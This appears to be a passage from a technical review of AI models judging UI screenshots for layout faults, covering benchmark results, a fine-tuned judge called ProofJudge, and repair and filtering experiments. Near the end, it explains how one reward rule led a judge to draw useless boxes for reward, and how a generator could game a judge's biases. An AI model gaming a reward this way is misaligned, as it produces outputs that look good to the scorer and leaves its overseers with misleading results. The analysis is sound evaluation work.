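With the best combination, accuracy reached 100% on at least one application but varied widely between applications. Applications averaged only five screenshots each, so a perfect score requires only a few correct answers. Providing a bug-free screenshot also turns the task back into a comparison, and no such screenshot exists for a newly generated page.

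### ScreenProof's main test

Sun and colleagues tested judges on 2,765 phone screenshots without giving them a reference to compare against. Of these, 607 were clean (120 real and 487 generated), and each of the others had one fault that a program had introduced into the page's code. The judge had to draw a box around every fault.

| Judge | Clean real screenshots flagged | Clean generated pages flagged | General faults found | Style faults and transplants found | Precision | F1 |
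|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% | 35% | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 62% | 82% | 49% | 49% | 22% | 0.31 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% | 25% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 66% | 40% | 26% | 22% | 0.26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 45% | 31% | 17% | 20% | 0.22 |
| ProofJudge | 2% | 9% | 59% | 25% | 62% | 0.48 |

Claude Opus 5.5 found the most faults of the five general-purpose models, but it drew roughly 4,800 boxes to find about 1,060 faults. Its F1 is almost the same as gpt-6.1-sol's, although it flagged more than twice as many of the clean generated pages. These false alarms have little effect on F1 because only 22% of the test pages are clean. If a team generated 1,000 pages and 100 of them had a fault, then at the published rates Argon would box the right element on about 40 of the faulty pages and flag 162 of the 900 clean ones.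 Claude would box the right element on 49 and flag 738 clean ones.

Argon found 53% of the changed corner radii and 50% of the changed accent colours, but only 38% of the general faults, such as overlaps and missing images. One might expect general faults to be easier to find, because a style fault is wrong only in that it differs from the rest of the page. Argon found only 15% of the foreign icons, and about a quarter of the 19 that a majority of AI viewers had called visibly out of place.

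Results for a single fault type can depend heavily on which pages are tested. On the first 576 pages, which had only 24 radius faults, Argon and gpt-6.1-sol each found 83% of them, but on the full set they found 53% and 47% of such faults.

Some misses may come from inaccurate boxes. According to *MUIAnno* (2026), a benchmark of mobile screens annotated by experts, the boxes general-purpose models draw often only partly overlap the elements they should enclose. However, scoring at the lower IoU threshold raised the judges' scores only slightly, so inaccurate boxes explain at most a small part of the missed faults.

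The main test doesn't include a fault like the middle pricing card sitting 4 px too low. Its general faults include overlap, overflow and reordered sections, but not misalignment or uneven gaps, and its results don't separate small changes from large ones.

### Text faults and their size

The separate text layout test has 367 faults, 75 clean pages and 71 hard negatives. It comes closer to measuring sensitivity because several kinds of fault have known sizes, which the table converts to pixels for 16 px text.

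| Fault | Size in 16 px text | Argon | gpt-6.1-sol | Opus 5.5 | ProofJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters too close | 1.3 or 1.9 px closer | 17% | 27% | 73% | 5% |
| Letters wider apart than in similar labels | 1.0 to 4.8 px wider | 41% | 59% | 80% | 46% |
| Lines too close | line height 12.8 or 14.4 px | 60% | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| Lines further apart than in similar paragraphs | line height 28.8 or 35.2 px | 18% | 35% | 35% | 0% |
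| Short label wraps | | 43% | 26% | 43% | 26% |
| Lone last word or character | | 22% | 25% | 55% | 14% |
| Word broken in the middle | | 86% | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| Needless ellipsis | | 81% | 81% | 82% | 96% |
| **All faults** | | 47% | 54% | 72% | 43% |
| **Clean pages flagged** | | 32% | 49% | 80% | 15% |
| **Hard negatives flagged** | | 56% | 68% | 96% | 13% |

The judges missed almost all of the smallest changes. When the program tightened a label by 0.08 em, which moves the letters about 1.3 px closer together, Argon found 3% of the faults and gpt-6.1-sol found 9%. The paper gives no separate figures for the tighter setting of 0.12 em, or 1.9 px. If the 66 labels were split evenly between the two settings, which fits the published percentages, Argon found about 30% of the faults at 0.12 em and gpt-6.1-sol found about 45%. In that case, tightening by an extra 0.6 px per letter would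 have greatly increased detection.

When the program widened a label by about 1 px (0.06 em) per letter, Argon found none of the faults and gpt-6.1-sol found 8%. The test has only 46 widened labels, spread over several amounts of widening, so 8% is probably one or two labels.

These results don't establish a detection threshold in CSS pixels. The screenshots are 720 px wide, so if the browser laid the pages out at 360 px, as many phones do, a 1.3 px change in the CSS spanned 2.6 px in the screenshot. The gaps between letters also vary with the font, so tightening a label's letter spacing by 1.3 px may not make its letters touch. Sun and colleagues report no human ratings at each defect strength, so it is unclear how many of the labels the judges missed would have bothered anyone.

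Broken words were easier to find. Argon found 86% of them and gpt-6.1-sol found them all. A broken word or an ellipsis changes the text a model reads, so the model can find it without measuring a distance, whereas tight letters leave the words intact. This plausibly explains much of the table, but nobody has tested it. But Argon and gpt-6.1-sol also found most of the crowded lines, even though those leave the words intact too.

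### Unusual spacing that is consistent

A judge should report nothing on the hard negatives, where the unusual spacing is the same on every similar element. Argon flagged 56% of these pages, gpt-6.1-sol flagged 68%, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 96%.

The judges would have made many of these reports anyway, since they flagged 32%, 49% and 80% of the ordinary clean pages in this test. Consistent but unusual spacing raised the rates by 24, 19 and 16 percentage points. With about 70 pages in each group, chance is unlikely to explain all three increases. The judges evidently flag unusual spacing without comparing it with the rest of the page. On one page where every label had the same spacing, gpt-6.1-sol drew 11 boxes.

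Some of the extra reports may be defensible where the spacing was widest. Still, ProofJudge flagged slightly fewer hard negatives than clean pages and found 46% of the labels that did differ from their neighbours, as we would expect from a judge that compares neighbouring labels.

### Overflow and overlap in commercial apps

*UI-Lens* makes the task easier by asking about one kind of fault at a time. For text overflow, the prompt defines the fault, lists exceptions such as watermarks, and gives steps for checking the screen. The score depends only on whether the model was right that the screenshot has the fault, so an inaccurate bounding box doesn't lower it.

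The *UI-Lens* paper reports that ten models averaged an F1 of 20.36% for text overflow and 31.21% for overlapping containers, and it describes performance on such boundary faults as near random. Sun and colleagues quote an average of 22.19% for text overflow across nine models. The supplement to *UI-Lens* also lists nine models, so the two text-overflow figures probably reflect different sets of models.

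If half of the screenshots had the fault, tossing a coin would give an F1 of 50%. The lower score of 20% suggests that many models answered "no" to most of the faulty screens. With a precision of 50%, for example, an F1 of 20% means a recall of 12.5%.

The nine listed models include GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none is newer than August 2025. Current models may do better, but no newer results on this benchmark appear to be available.

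### Training a judge on injected defects

For ProofJudge, Sun and colleagues used defects made in code to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with 9 billion parameters. Before training, the model flagged 83% of the clean real screenshots and 89% of the clean generated pages as defective, and its F1 was 0.04.

The training set has 17,285 rows, each pairing a screenshot with the correct verdict and a box for every fault. The page is clean in 42% of the rows, and 2,711 rows have two to four faults. The team used LoRA, a method that leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. The rank of these matrices limits how much the model can change. On the same data, F1 on the main test rose from 0.40 at rank 16 to 0.45 at rank 64 and 0.48 at rank 128.

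ProofJudge and Argon each found about 40% of the faults overall. ProofJudge had a higher F1 because it was more precise, with 62% of its boxes correct, compared with 35% of Argon's.

A confidence threshold prevents many of ProofJudge's false alarms on clean pages. Each answer includes a verdict, and a program reads the probability that the model assigned to the page being clean. The program keeps the findings only if this probability is below 0.01099, which means the model must put the probability of a fault above about 98.9%. If ProofJudge boxes the middle pricing card but gives a 3% chance that the page is clean, the program discards the box.

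The team chose the cut on separate validation pages, taking the value with the highest F1 among those that kept false alarms within 15% on both real and generated pages. Without the cut, ProofJudge flagged 25% of the clean real screenshots and 58% of the clean generated pages, and its F1 was 0.46. With it, the rates fell to 2% and 9%. A model that assigns a probability of at least 98.9% to a fault on 9% of clean generated pages is clearly overconfident, so the 98.9% is a setting to tune rather than a true probability.

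The cut also complicates the comparison, because ProofJudge is the only judge with a tuned one. It is also the only judge that finds a useful share of the faults and stays within the 15% limit, but without the cut it flagged more clean pages of both kinds than Argon did. A fairer test would collect a confidence rating with each of Argon's answers and tune a cut for Argon on the same validation pages.

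Even after training, ProofJudge found only 5% of the foreign icons, 5% of the labels with tight letters and none of the 17 paragraphs with unusually tall lines. The training didn't change the part of the model that encodes the image, which might limit how well it detects small differences in spacing. But training that part as well didn't improve the results in the team's earlier experiment on a different task.

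### How a scoring rule can encourage false alarms

An earlier version of ProofJudge, which judged screens against a named brand's design rules, shows how training can make a judge flag too much. After supervised training, Sun and colleagues trained it further with a reward that deducted 1.0 for the first box on a clean page. On a faulty page, the reward deducted 0.6 for reporting nothing but only 0.05 for a box in the wrong place.

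Suppose the judge believes that a page is clean with probability p and has no idea where a fault might be. If it draws a box anyway, it avoids a net cost of 0.55 when the page is faulty and pays 1.0 when the page is clean. The guess is worthwhile on average when

(1 − p) × 0.55 > p × 1.0

This holds whenever p is below about 0.36. A judge can therefore get a higher reward by drawing a useless box than by drawing none, even when it assigns a one-in-three chance to nothing being wrong. The resulting model flagged all 75 clean generated pages in its test. The reward contributed to this, but so did the training data, which labelled the same clean picture correct for one brand and wrong for another.

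With a penalty of 1.5 for the first box on a clean page and no penalty for drawing no boxes, the share of clean pages flagged fell from 37% after supervised training to 18%, but recall on general faults also fell, from 57% to 40%. The published ProofJudge uses only supervised training, followed by the confidence cutoff.

### Whether ProofJudge has learned its own generator

ProofJudge had a lower F1 score than Argon on OwlEye's real screenshots, perhaps because it has partly learned to recognise how its own fault generator damages a page. The rates behind the two scores are consistent with this explanation.

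| | Faulty real screenshots flagged | Normal real screenshots flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96% | 28% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 99% | 53% | 2.2 |
| ProofJudge | 71% | 25% | 1.2 |

Here the judge only had to say whether the screen was faulty, so the simple formula for d′ is more appropriate than it was for *DiffSpot*. Argon and ProofJudge raised false alarms at similar rates, but Argon caught 25 percentage points more of the faulty screens. On the injected faults, the two had found equal shares and ProofJudge had raised far fewer false alarms. (Claude's d′ is close to Argon's, so its many false alarms on these screens may mostly reflect a looser criterion. Its recall is so near 100% that the estimate is rough.)

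Unfamiliar types of fault probably don't explain ProofJudge's lower standing, because its training set includes missing images, null values and overlaps, which make up most of the OwlEye faults. The confidence cutoff also worked less well outside the original test, and ProofJudge flagged more than the 2% of clean real screenshots it had flagged there. Argon's rate rose too, but only from 18% to 28%.

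The screens may be part of the problem, because they come from Android apps of about ten years ago, whereas ProofJudge's faulty training pages were mostly generated in current phone styles. The published results can't separate this effect from that of sharing a fault generator. A second team could separate them by adding faults to the same test pages with its own program. If ProofJudge's lead over Argon shrank, the shared generator would probably explain part of the original lead.

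ProofJudge's lead is also less secure than it looks from the 0.48. ProofJudge and Argon tied at 0.31 on the first 576 pages of the main test. The team also scored seven variants on the full test before choosing one, so they knew the test results when they chose. This is less of a concern because they had fixed each variant on validation pages beforehand and didn't choose the highest-scoring one.

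### Repairing pages with a judge's findings

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a judge's findings help another model repair a page. They used 85 pages that each had one element whose corner radius, accent colour or surface differed from its neighbours, and 40 clean pages. The repair model, gpt-6.1-sol, received the HTML, the screenshot and one of several hints.

A fault counted as fixed if at least three quarters of the wrong pixels in its box returned to normal. A clean page counted as altered if more than 1% of its pixels changed. In the last two rows of the table, the judge only selected which pages to send for repair, and the repair model received no hint.

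| Hint or filter | Faults fixed | Clean pages altered |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 95% | 12% |
| The true fault and its place | 95% | 0% |
| Argon's findings | 55% | 15% |
| ProofJudge's findings | 25% | 0% |
| Argon chooses the pages | 72% | 10% |
| ProofJudge chooses the pages | 28% | 5% |

Argon's findings lowered the fix rate because the repair model had instructions to fix only the reported problems that were real and to change nothing else. When Argon boxed the wrong button, the repair model left the faulty one alone. Using the judge only to choose pages partly avoids this problem and raised the fix rate with Argon to 72%.

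The percentages for clean pages differ only slightly. With 40 pages, 12% is five pages and 15% is six. Each condition ran once, and an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

Access to the code probably explains much of the repair success, as in the *AUV-Bench* repair task. In the main test, where gpt-6.1-sol had only the screenshot, it found 47% of the changed radii and 54% of the changed surfaces. When it also had the code, it repaired every radius and surface fault in the smaller repair set. The code is normally available for a newly generated page, so a judge given only the screenshot loses that advantage.

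### Using a judge as a filter or a reward

ProofJudge raises few enough false alarms on clean pages to serve as a filter, but it would miss many faults. It flagged 42% of the pages in the main test, which implies that it flagged about half of the faulty ones. On 1,000 generated pages, 100 of them faulty with the same mix of faults, it would flag about 51 faulty pages and 81 clean ones. A designer would look at 132 pages instead of 1,000, but 49 faulty pages would go unseen. ProofJudge may therefore be useful as a first pass before an optional review, but it is a poor last check before publication.

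Adding a stronger judge after ProofJudge removes more false alarms but can't recover faults that ProofJudge missed. When gpt-6.1-sol examined only the pages that ProofJudge had flagged, the share of clean generated pages it flagged fell from 36% to 4%, and its recall fell from 37% to 28%. Running Argon on only the flagged pages cut its cost from $4.42 to $1.88 per 1,000 test pages, but F1 fell from 0.37 to 0.33. The saving would be larger where most pages are clean.

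If a judge's verdicts are used to reward a page generator, the reward has to rise when the page improves. Suppose the generator earns 1 point when the judge passes its page and 0 when the judge flags it. Claude Opus 5.5 passed only 20% of the clean pages in the text layout test, so removing every fault from a page would raise the expected reward by at most 0.2 points. With Argon as the judge, fixing labels tightened by 1.3 px would hardly change the reward, because Argon almost never detects them.

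A reward can also push a generator in the wrong direction, which is a worse problem. Argon passed 68% of the ordinary clean pages but only 44% of the hard negatives, which had consistent but unusual spacing. A generator trained on its verdicts would gain 0.24 points on average by giving up such spacing, even on a page where every label matched. Over many training steps, it could learn to use conventional spacing without learning to make it consistent. Before using a judge as a reward, an experimenter should therefore compare its average reward for clean pages, faulted pages and hard negatives made from the same designs, and reject it if it scores the hard negatives much like the faulted pages.
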